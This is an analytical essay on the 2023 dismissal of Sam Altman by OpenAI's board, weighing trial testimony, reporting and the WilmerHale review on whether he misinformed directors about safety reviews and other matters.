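# Does an AI company chief executive's candor matter for safety? The case of Sam Altman and OpenAI

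## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, and Sam Altman, one of its founders, is its chief executive. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board dismissed him for not being "consistently candid" with them. By the following Tuesday, the company had agreed to reinstate him. The directors gave the public no examples at the time. Much of what outsiders now know comes from sworn testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that Elon Musk, another founder, brought over OpenAI's shift toward operating for profit. A jury in Oakland heard the case in April and May 2026.

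In this dispute, candor means giving the people entitled to information what they need for their decisions, without false statements or misleading omissions. At OpenAI, those people were the directors of a charity. Whether a lack of candor makes AI less safe depends a good deal on who is entitled to the information and what they can do with it.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders said they wanted to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (quoted in O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*). But large models need enormous amounts of computing power, and a nonprofit can't sell shares to pay for it. In 2019 OpenAI therefore placed a for-profit business under the nonprofit, moved nearly all its staff into that business, and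 left the nonprofit's directors in charge of the whole organization. Microsoft became the largest investor. It had put in $13 billion by November 2023 (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*) but had no director of its own on the board.

The board that could dismiss the chief executive belonged to a nonprofit, so it answered to no shareholders. In announcing the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and said its board's fundamental responsibility was to advance the mission and preserve the principles of the Charter, the company's founding statement of how it means to behave. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do) benefits all of humanity. The independent directors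 held no equity, so they did not gain through shares when the company's value rose.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the Oakland jury that such directors owe duties of care, loyalty and fidelity to the mission, Piedmont Exedra reported. He said they oversee the officers but do not manage the organization, and that one of their most important tasks is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. If they decide that the chief executive is not advancing the mission, they may properly fire that person. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his opinions on OpenAI's conduct assumed facts that they still had to prove, but his account of the general duties did not depend on those facts.

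In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six directors. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in 2018; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had joined in late 2021.

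The board had recently shrunk. Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, left in 2023 after three years, and Sutskever, testifying under oath in October 2025, recalled "a sequence of rapid departures". According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible while a majority of directors were "obviously friendly with Sam". After the departures, the three independent directors still made up only half of the six-member board, so they needed the support of one of the insiders, which Sutskever provided.

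### What the directors could see

The board oversaw OpenAI but did not manage it, so it relied mostly on Altman and the people under him for information about the company. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure only worked if the organization's leadership kept the board informed. In a video deposition that Local News Matters (2026) covered, Toner said, "I was used to the board not being informed about things." Neither woman worked at OpenAI's offices. Sutskever remembered seeing McCauley there about as often as there were board meetings, and he believed that Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time.

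The board could also learn about the company from Sutskever and Brockman, who were directors and worked there every day. But Altman ran the business they reported on, and an outside director who doubted what he told her had no staff of her own to check it.

This mattered most for decisions about releasing new models. Those decisions were reviewed by the deployment safety board (DSB), a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that was not a board of directors. According to a paper Microsoft wrote for the British government's AI Safety Summit (Microsoft, 2023), the two companies set up the DSB in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed one had to be reviewed before its first release or before its use in a further product. Teams from the companies prepared files for the DSB on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, with adversarial testing (deliberate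 attempts to make the model misbehave) and outside evaluations where appropriate. Several models, including GPT-4, went through this process. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of each of its own finished products.

That is the companies' description of their own procedure, written for a government audience. Toner's account was less flattering. She testified that the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*), and she compared building AI models to alchemy, with no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe. She was still worried about the DSB's "fragility" when she gave her deposition. If she is right about the testing, a director could not simply ask for a model's safety score, but needed to know whether a review had taken place and what the reviewers thought,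 and depended on the company's management for both.

### From Friday to Tuesday

In autumn 2023 Sutskever took his concerns about Altman to the independent directors and, at their request, wrote them a 52-page memo. The directors came to believe that Altman was dishonest with them and resisted their oversight. On Thursday 16 November Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The four voted unanimously, without Altman's or Brockman's knowledge. Field (2026) reported the signing, based on trial exhibits, in The Verge article *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*.

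At noon on Friday, Altman joined a video meeting with the four, and Sutskever told him that he was out. Brockman learned in a separate call shortly afterwards that he would lose his board seat but keep his job. In a public statement the same day, the directors wrote that after a "deliberative review process" they had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". OpenAI declined to say what the lack of candor had been about. Brockman resigned within hours and wrote that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened". Altman posted that he had loved his time at OpenAI and did not address the charge. Microsoft said it remained committed to Murati and her team.

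At a meeting over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied to the effect that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. That reply would be almost unthinkable to a director of an ordinary company, but it is at least a possible position for a director whose duty is to the mission. Sutskever himself could imagine agreeing with it in extreme circumstances, but he said that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

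The directors also talked to Anthropic, a competing AI company whose leaders, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, had left senior roles at OpenAI in 2020. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday, Toner told the board about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. A call with both Amodeis followed, in which Anthropic's side expressed excitement but also raised practical obstacles. The talks were "extremely" brief. Drew noted in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that a deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more open to it, Toner most of all, though he could not say definitively that anybody had argued for it. This account relies on the memory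 of one participant, Sutskever, who testified under oath two years later.

Meanwhile Murati, whom the board had chosen to steady the company, was trying to bring Altman back. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about his chances of returning between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman wrote that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps", and asked why the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. Around 2:30 on Monday morning, Murati described the outlook as "very bad". The board had issued a second statement on Sunday, standing by its decision and blaming Altman's "lack of transparency". It now replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

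More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned. The company had roughly 770 employees at the time, according to *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (Metz, 2023), so about 97 percent of them signed. Murati's name was first on the letter, and Sutskever signed too. He testified that he had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way".

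Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave credible. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone else at OpenAI who wanted to come, and the letter's signatories said they would go. Nadella testified in 2026 that he had feared a mass departure and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk, according to Courthouse News. The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive but no way to make the staff stay, and Microsoft supplied much of the computing power that OpenAI's models ran on.

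On Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced a deal in principle. The formal terms came eight days later, in messages to staff from Altman and the new chairman, Bret Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Altman returned as chief executive and Murati as chief technology officer. Of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Neither Altman nor Brockman had a seat on this initial board. Microsoft got a non-voting observer. Taylor and Summers were to oversee a review of what had happened, and in December they hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it.

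Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, later testified that she had worried at the time because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

### Criticism of the board's handling

Few people thought the directors had handled the dismissal well. MacLellan (2023) wrote in Fortune on the Tuesday that they had apparently bungled the firing and put the business and its investments at risk. Nadella, whom the decision had surprised, testified that it was "amateur city" and that he could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

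Sutskever's criticism is the most telling because he had wanted Altman gone. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy, he said that the process "was rushed" because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. That is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in the public statement. His memo had suggested people the directors might talk to, but he did not know whether they had done so and recalled no discussion with them about it. Sutskever still held a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But the admission reflects on his own conduct as much as on anyone's, which makes it easier to believe.

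The directors had a reason for secrecy. Sutskever sent his memo only to the three independents because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". A board that believes this about its chief executive can hardly consult widely before acting. Toner put some of the blame for the collapse on Murati, whose concerns had helped persuade the board but who then seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team so. In Toner's account, Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realize that her own position would decide it.

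This point has some merit, but it does not excuse the silence. Staff and investors had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without details. The poor process is also weak evidence about whether the accusation was true, because directors can mishandle a dismissal whether or not they have good grounds for it.

### How OpenAI is governed now

In October 2025 OpenAI completed a second restructuring. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the operating company became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with the shareholders' interests. The Foundation remained in control, and its OpenAI equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*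 (4 December 2026). People Matters reported that Microsoft disclosed a stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI Group.

The two sides dispute how much control the Foundation has in practice. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that it was only nominally in charge. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, he said its leaders had hired employees only a month before the trial and mainly made grants. Eddy, representing OpenAI, countered that the case against the company relied little on law, evidence or common sense.

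The Foundation and the company have separate boards with overlapping members, and Taylor chairs both. In July 2026 two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, read the appointments as preparation for a stock-market listing that could come in 2027. After a listing, the directors would also have public shareholders to consider.

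Oversight of releases has changed more. OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*). The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch. Directors thus hold a formal veto over releases, but they have to decide based on what the company's staff show them.

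In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and this committee. While at OpenAI, he had helped invent a central method for training language models. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether AI models could endanger the people who make them. When he joined the board, he wrote that he saw a significant near-term risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, and that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

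## What directors and executives say happened

In May 2024, six months after the dismissal, Toner gave her first extensive account of it on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that for years Altman had made the board's job difficult by "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and, in some cases, lying outright. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quoted her as saying that all four directors who fired him had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". A day after the podcast came out, Altman said he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with her recollection.

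Toner was not under oath then. In 2026 the Oakland jury watched video depositions from her, McCauley and Murati, and Sutskever testified in the courtroom. Toner told the jury that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" and had "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She had said on the podcast that Altman could always find an innocuous-sounding explanation for any one case. That may be so, but the evidence for a pattern depends on the individual cases, and some are much better supported than others.

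### ChatGPT and the Startup Fund

"We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said of the product's launch in November 2022. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported that in her deposition she recalled seeing screenshots there and said such omissions led her to believe Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives a different version, taken from Business Insider, in which she first heard of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. In both versions, management had not told her. Zilis, then also a director, testified that the board, by which she presumably meant the outside directors, "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief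 says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Altman appears to accept that he gave the board no notice of ChatGPT's launch. He says nobody expected it to matter. OpenAI saw it as a low-key research release, the underlying model had been available for about eight months, and he says he had talked with the board a good deal about a broader release plan. The Atlantic reported that when some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, the highest guess was 100,000, which supports his account of expectations. The omission would be a clear breach if the directors had told Altman to report such releases, but *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a post that examines her claims in turn, points out that no such rule has come to light. However, The Atlantic also reported that many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't realize the launch had happened.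 A director charged with oversight might reasonably have wanted to hear about it.

Toner's next example was the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. She said Altman never told the board that he owned it, although he "constantly" claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI agrees that the fund was in his name. It said in February 2024 that this had been the easiest way to start quickly, that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary, and that Altman had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. His ownership ended that April.

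Even if OpenAI is right that Altman made no money from the fund, the directors needed to know who owned it. They could not judge a possible conflict of interest that nobody had mentioned to them, so the charge of omission can still be valid.

The word "constantly" is harder to support. The post on Toner's interview describes a search for public statements by Altman that he had no financial interest in OpenAI, which found only narrower ones, about equity. (Toner may have meant what he told the board in private.) At a Senate hearing in 2023, for instance, a senator remarked that Altman must make a lot of money, and Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI". In court in 2026 he confirmed that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he once ran, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI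 Chat With Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that Altman had misled the Senate. Altman's lawyers later complained in a brief about "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", as Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reported. The Senate answer was accurate if "equity" means shares held directly. It was also incomplete, though the senator's remark was close to a joke and Altman had seconds to reply.

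### What the board heard about safety reviews

Toner's most serious charge was that Altman had on several occasions given the board "inaccurate information" about the company's few formal safety processes, and that the directors therefore could not know how well those processes worked. She gave no example in the interview.

Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, gave an example in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the DSB, the joint safety committee with Microsoft, had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Altman did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

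The claim about the three enhancements fits the charge of a lack of candor better than anything on Toner's podcast list. It concerns a specific factual statement to the people responsible for oversight, which could be checked against the committee's records. Altman might have confused pending approvals with ones already given, but the directors would still have had the wrong information. The India test is less clear-cut because Microsoft ran it, and Altman's silence counts against him only if he knew about it.

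Hagey worked from insiders' accounts, and Sutskever's deposition provides a small test of her reporting. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy showed him an article on the firing that Hagey had published in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025, for which he had not spoken to her. He confirmed her statement that he had been waiting for a board that would allow Altman's replacement, but corrected her statement that he had expected the staff to cheer. Getting his strategy right and his state of mind somewhat wrong is roughly what one would expect of a careful reporter working from other people's memories.

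Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, also published in 2025, draws on several hundred interviews, many of them with current and former OpenAI employees. It is more useful for the wider setting, because Hao treats the dismissal as one episode in a critique of how AI companies accumulate power. Neither author was in the boardroom, and later sworn testimony is better evidence where it covers the same events.

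### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. She said on the podcast that Altman then "started lying to other board members" to get her off the board. The New York Times had already described the alleged lie. According to people with knowledge of the conversations, Altman called other directors and told them that McCauley wanted Toner removed. When they asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal's sources said, more mildly, that Altman had left one director with a misleading perception of another's view.

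For two years the story depended on Toner and unnamed sources. McCauley has now addressed it in her testimony, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She is the best source on what she wanted, but the person Altman called is the best witness to what he said about her.

Wanting Toner to leave was not improper. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever called her article "strange" and said that publishing it as a director was "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed her departure with Altman and "at least at one point" expressed support. That makes it harder to present the episode as a chief executive's private vendetta against a critic, but it doesn't answer the accusation that Altman misreported a colleague's opinion to win votes. Toner said that the directors were by then talking "pretty seriously" about whether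 to fire Altman, so each side was considering the other's removal.

### The Sutskever memo

After several conversations with Sutskever, the independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo. Sutskever responded with a memo, accusing Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He testified that he thought Altman should be fired. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

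Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) described Sutskever's trial testimony as an admission that he had collected evidence for about a year. His deposition supports the narrower claim that he had thought about removing Altman for that long. He rejected the word "planning", and he gathered the screenshots after the directors asked for them. The difference matters because a year spent collecting evidence would look much more like a campaign against Altman.

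Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. When Eddy took Sutskever through the memo and asked for the source of each charge, Sutskever usually named Murati. According to one passage, Altman was pushed out of Y Combinator for "similar behaviors". Sutskever had heard that from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, so the claim had gone through three people before any outside director read it. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't speak to Diane Yoon, who according to the memo had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had "fully believed" Murati. He now says that second-hand knowledge can be very useful but is "an invitation for further investigation".

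In the memo, Sutskever also faults Altman for avoiding a decision, which may be poor management but doesn't necessarily involve deception. Dario Amodei, while still at OpenAI, had wanted to run all of its research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these conditions were unfair, but he criticized Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them.

Sutskever did have some first-hand knowledge. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". Murati also described, from her own experience, Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She had complained to him in writing well before the crisis, so she did not invent her grievances for the board's benefit. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which Field quoted at length, she wrote that constant panic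 was causing "chaos and churn" and asked Altman to bring his concerns to her directly so that she would not hear them from others. But the passages Field quoted are about bad management, and Murati testified that her criticism was "completely management related".

Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Much of Sutskever's file came from Murati, so their concerns were not fully independent, and counting the number of accusers overstates the strength of the case.

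The same caution applies to parts of McCauley's testimony. Piedmont Exedra reported that she spoke of "repeated crisis events" stemming from Altman's behavior, and *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) quotes her describing a "toxic culture of lying". The board was hearing that others at the company had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty. McCauley could testify directly that the directors had lost confidence in what he told them, but her account of the company's culture largely repeated what others had told her.

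### The GPT-4 Turbo review

The most complete evidence concerns the release of a new model. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had determined that the model did not need to go through the DSB, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026). Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and is now its chief strategy officer. She said there was "misalignment" between the two men, and that what Kwon told her and what Altman told her "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the DSB.

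Peters did not name the model. McCauley identified it as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, in testimony that Sarkari Forms reported. The Sutskever memo has a section titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", and Eddy referred to its subject as "the Turbo matter". All three almost certainly describe the same event.

Molo gave a more damaging version when he questioned David Schizer, the expert on nonprofits. He contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. Murati's testimony supports the second claim but conflicts with the first, because if she made sure the model went through the DSB, it did have a review. Both accounts could be true if the review came only after the release, but neither, as reported, includes that detail.

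Murati's account is more credible than Molo's because she was describing her own actions under oath, whereas he was an advocate asking an expert to assume facts that he hoped to prove. Sutskever could not settle the question because he didn't know whether the model had gone through the DSB. At the time he thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed a review, but he later realized that he hadn't known. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, and he said no.

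If Murati is right about both conversations, Altman gave his chief technology officer false information about whether a new model needed a safety review. It was a lie only if he knew the information was false. He could have misunderstood Kwon or relied on another lawyer, and a word like "misalignment" is consistent with either. Kwon's account would help a great deal, but Peters's article includes no comment from him or Altman on the episode.

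Altman's false statement would have mattered even if it was an innocent mistake. By Murati's account, the model went through the review because she didn't take his word for it. Schizer, relying on Molo's version of the facts, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His point applies to the false statement even if the review was not skipped.

### The witnesses' interests and Altman's answers

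Most of these witnesses had something at stake. Murati runs Thinking Machines Lab, which competes with OpenAI. But she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his removal, which suggests she was not set on destroying him. Sutskever, however, told the jury that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". She may have discussed it without deciding that she wanted it.

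Sutskever has his own AI company, Safe Superintelligence, but he told the jury that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so testimony that damaged OpenAI could cost him a lot of money. He still confirmed the memo's central charge and testified that Altman's behavior did not serve "any grand goal", including safe AGI. On balance, his finances make that testimony more credible.

Eddy asked about Toner's links to Anthropic. Toner was once associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker connected to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's Daniela Amodei. Together with the October paper and Toner's openness to a merger, this gives OpenAI some basis for arguing that she favored a competitor, but it has little bearing on whether the DSB approved one enhancement or three. Zilis has the most obvious conflict of interest because she works for Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company,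 and is the mother of four of his children. Musk owned a competing AI business and was asking the court to remove Altman from his post.

Altman, whose job was at stake, took the stand on 12 May 2026. According to the broadcaster DW, Molo began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said. When Molo pointed out that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that." He rejected the description, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Molo said this did not answer his question, which was whether Altman had misled people in business. "I do not think so," Altman said. He also said that he typically tells the truth but has told the occasional lie, according to the Daily Journal.

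Altman said less about the directors' charges. Asked about McCauley's claim that he had created a toxic culture of lying, he replied that he did "not hear" her testimony, Futurism reported. When The Verge asked him why the board had lost trust in him, he said that this was "a better question for them". In his sworn answers, he in effect denied being dishonest, but he did not explain what he told the board about the three GPT-4 enhancements, or which lawyer, if any, had told him that GPT-4 Turbo could skip its review.

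## What outside examinations found

Altman's testimony left most of the directors' specific charges unanswered. Three inquiries have examined the same charges, but none has produced a public finding on whether he lied to the directors. WilmerHale, the law firm hired by OpenAI's new board, could read the company's documents and question its people, but the board decided what the public would see. Two watchdog groups published their whole case in *The OpenAI Files*, but had no access to the company. The Oakland court could compel witnesses to testify publicly under oath, but it then dismissed the lawsuit on a question of dates.

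### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and neither had taken part in his dismissal. But nearly all the staff had just threatened to leave unless Altman ran the company, and a finding that he had deceived the old board could have revived that threat. Altman was also chief executive while the lawyers interviewed employees, which gave anyone who knew something damaging a reason to hesitate before speaking.

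Still, WilmerHale saw far more than any journalist could. According to OpenAI, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, the old board's advisers and other witnesses. It looked into management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and others it found itself. OpenAI did not name any of these issues.

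In March 2024 OpenAI published a six-paragraph summary of WilmerHale's review. The firm found "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the directors, and its most specific findings were about the directors' conduct. It found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to address their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. Sutskever also later testified that the process was rushed, and the haste is among the best-established facts of the affair.

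WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". A board may dismiss a chief executive for many reasons, and conduct that justifies dismissal is much more common than conduct that requires it. Misleading a board several times, for example, could justify dismissal without requiring it. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, therefore read too much into the finding by taking it to mean that the directors should not have fired him.

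WilmerHale also found that the board's public statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons. This confirms that the directors dismissed Altman because they thought he had not been candid, rather than for some hidden reason, but it does not establish that they were right about him. Gerut pointed out that OpenAI never explained what caused the loss of trust. The finding also can't apply to the whole statement, since the directors claimed in it a "deliberative review process" and WilmerHale found that there had been no full inquiry.

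After the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman regained his board seat. Three new directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI stressed their experience running and governing large organizations. The board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. The old directors had complained that they knew little about Altman's outside interests and depended heavily on management for information, and the two measures address those complaints. This is only slight evidence that WilmerHale took the complaints seriously, because companies often adopt such rules after a crisis.

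### Whether the dismissal was about safety

WilmerHale found that the decision to dismiss Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". It also ruled out concerns about the pace of development, the company's finances and its statements to investors, customers or business partners. Two months later, Toner said publicly that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. The two accounts appear to contradict each other.

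Both can be true. If Altman did overstate to the directors how many GPT-4 enhancements the DSB had approved, a director might have thought all of them harmless and still concluded that his reports were unreliable. The directors would then have dismissed him because they had lost trust in him, and a lawyer could accurately write that concern about the product was not the reason. This fits well with Toner's explanation that the directors acted on a pattern, not a single cause. The directors have not described any dangerous product that they were trying to stop.

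The accounts conflict if the directors gave particular weight to the reports about safety reviews. Toner complained that the board could not know how well the company's safety processes were working. That is a concern about product safety in the ordinary sense, even without a particular defect in mind. If it contributed to the board's decision, WilmerHale either missed it or used "product safety" very narrowly. Resolving the question would require the interview notes, or at least an account of whether the lawyers compared what Altman told the board with the DSB's records.

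The two accounts are probably compatible as worded, but people on both sides have made claims that go beyond that wording. Toner and McCauley criticized OpenAI in The Economist in May 2024, and Taylor and Summers replied there that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman. "AI safety" is a much broader term than "product safety", and "necessitated" is as demanding a standard as "mandate". On the other side, Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, wrote that the firing had been attributed to concerns about Altman's leadership and communication with the board, "particularly regarding AI safety". The board's statement of 17 November did not give safety as a reason for the dismissal.

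### The OpenAI Files

The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, two nonprofit groups that monitor technology companies, published *The OpenAI Files* in June 2025. OpenAI was then planning its second restructuring, and the groups wanted to change the plan. They asked for the limits on investors' profits to stay and for the mission to keep its legal priority. They feared that control would pass from a nonprofit board with a duty to the public to a company with duties to shareholders. (When the restructuring went through that October, the nonprofit remained formally in control.)

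The report covers four areas: the restructuring, the chief executive's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest on the board. Its compilers drew on more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The sources were legal complaints, press articles, social media posts and open letters. Nolan noted that much of the material had already appeared in the media. OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment.

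The groups bluntly criticize Altman's integrity. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, said the research showed that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members". She also accused him of self-dealing and of being unwilling to spend money on making products safe. The report brings together the directors' complaints, the Startup Fund and the exit agreements, along with older stories from Altman's time at Loopt, his first company, and at Y Combinator.

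A collection like this makes the accusations easier to find and check, but not more likely to be true. Many of the articles among its two hundred sources trace back to the same few events and people, and critics building a case have little reason to include evidence that weakens it. For example, the claim that the incubator Y Combinator pushed Altman out for misconduct also appears in the Sutskever memo, where it was third-hand. Paul Graham, a Y Combinator founder, has publicly denied that it fired Altman. He says he and his co-founder told Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI, and would have been happy for him to stay.

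Quotations lose their context in the same way. Nolan repeated a report in The Atlantic that Murati told staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Murati later swore that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. Both statements may be honest, because she could have doubted his fitness to lead the company to AGI and still thought firing him that week would wreck it. But a reader who sees only the first statement will misjudge her position. Nolan also repeated a report from Hao's book that Dario and Daniela Amodei had described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". The Amodeis knew Altman well, but they were his competitors by the time the book appeared.

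Two of the charges against Altman's candor can be tested against documents, which makes them more useful than another round of recollections.

### The exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke it, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many employees that stake was worth far more than their salary.

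Altman responded on X the next day. He confirmed that the exit documents had contained a provision about canceling equity, and said that OpenAI had never used it and never would. He called the episode one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He said the company had started correcting the paperwork about a month earlier.

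Piper then obtained the documents. The incorporation papers of the holding company for employees' equity gave OpenAI wide powers to take equity back from former staff or stop them from selling it. Altman had signed those papers on 10 April 2023. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then the head of personnel, had signed a termination letter that required a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep the vested equity. Lightcap had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Kwon said it was his fault that the language had stayed in place for so long.

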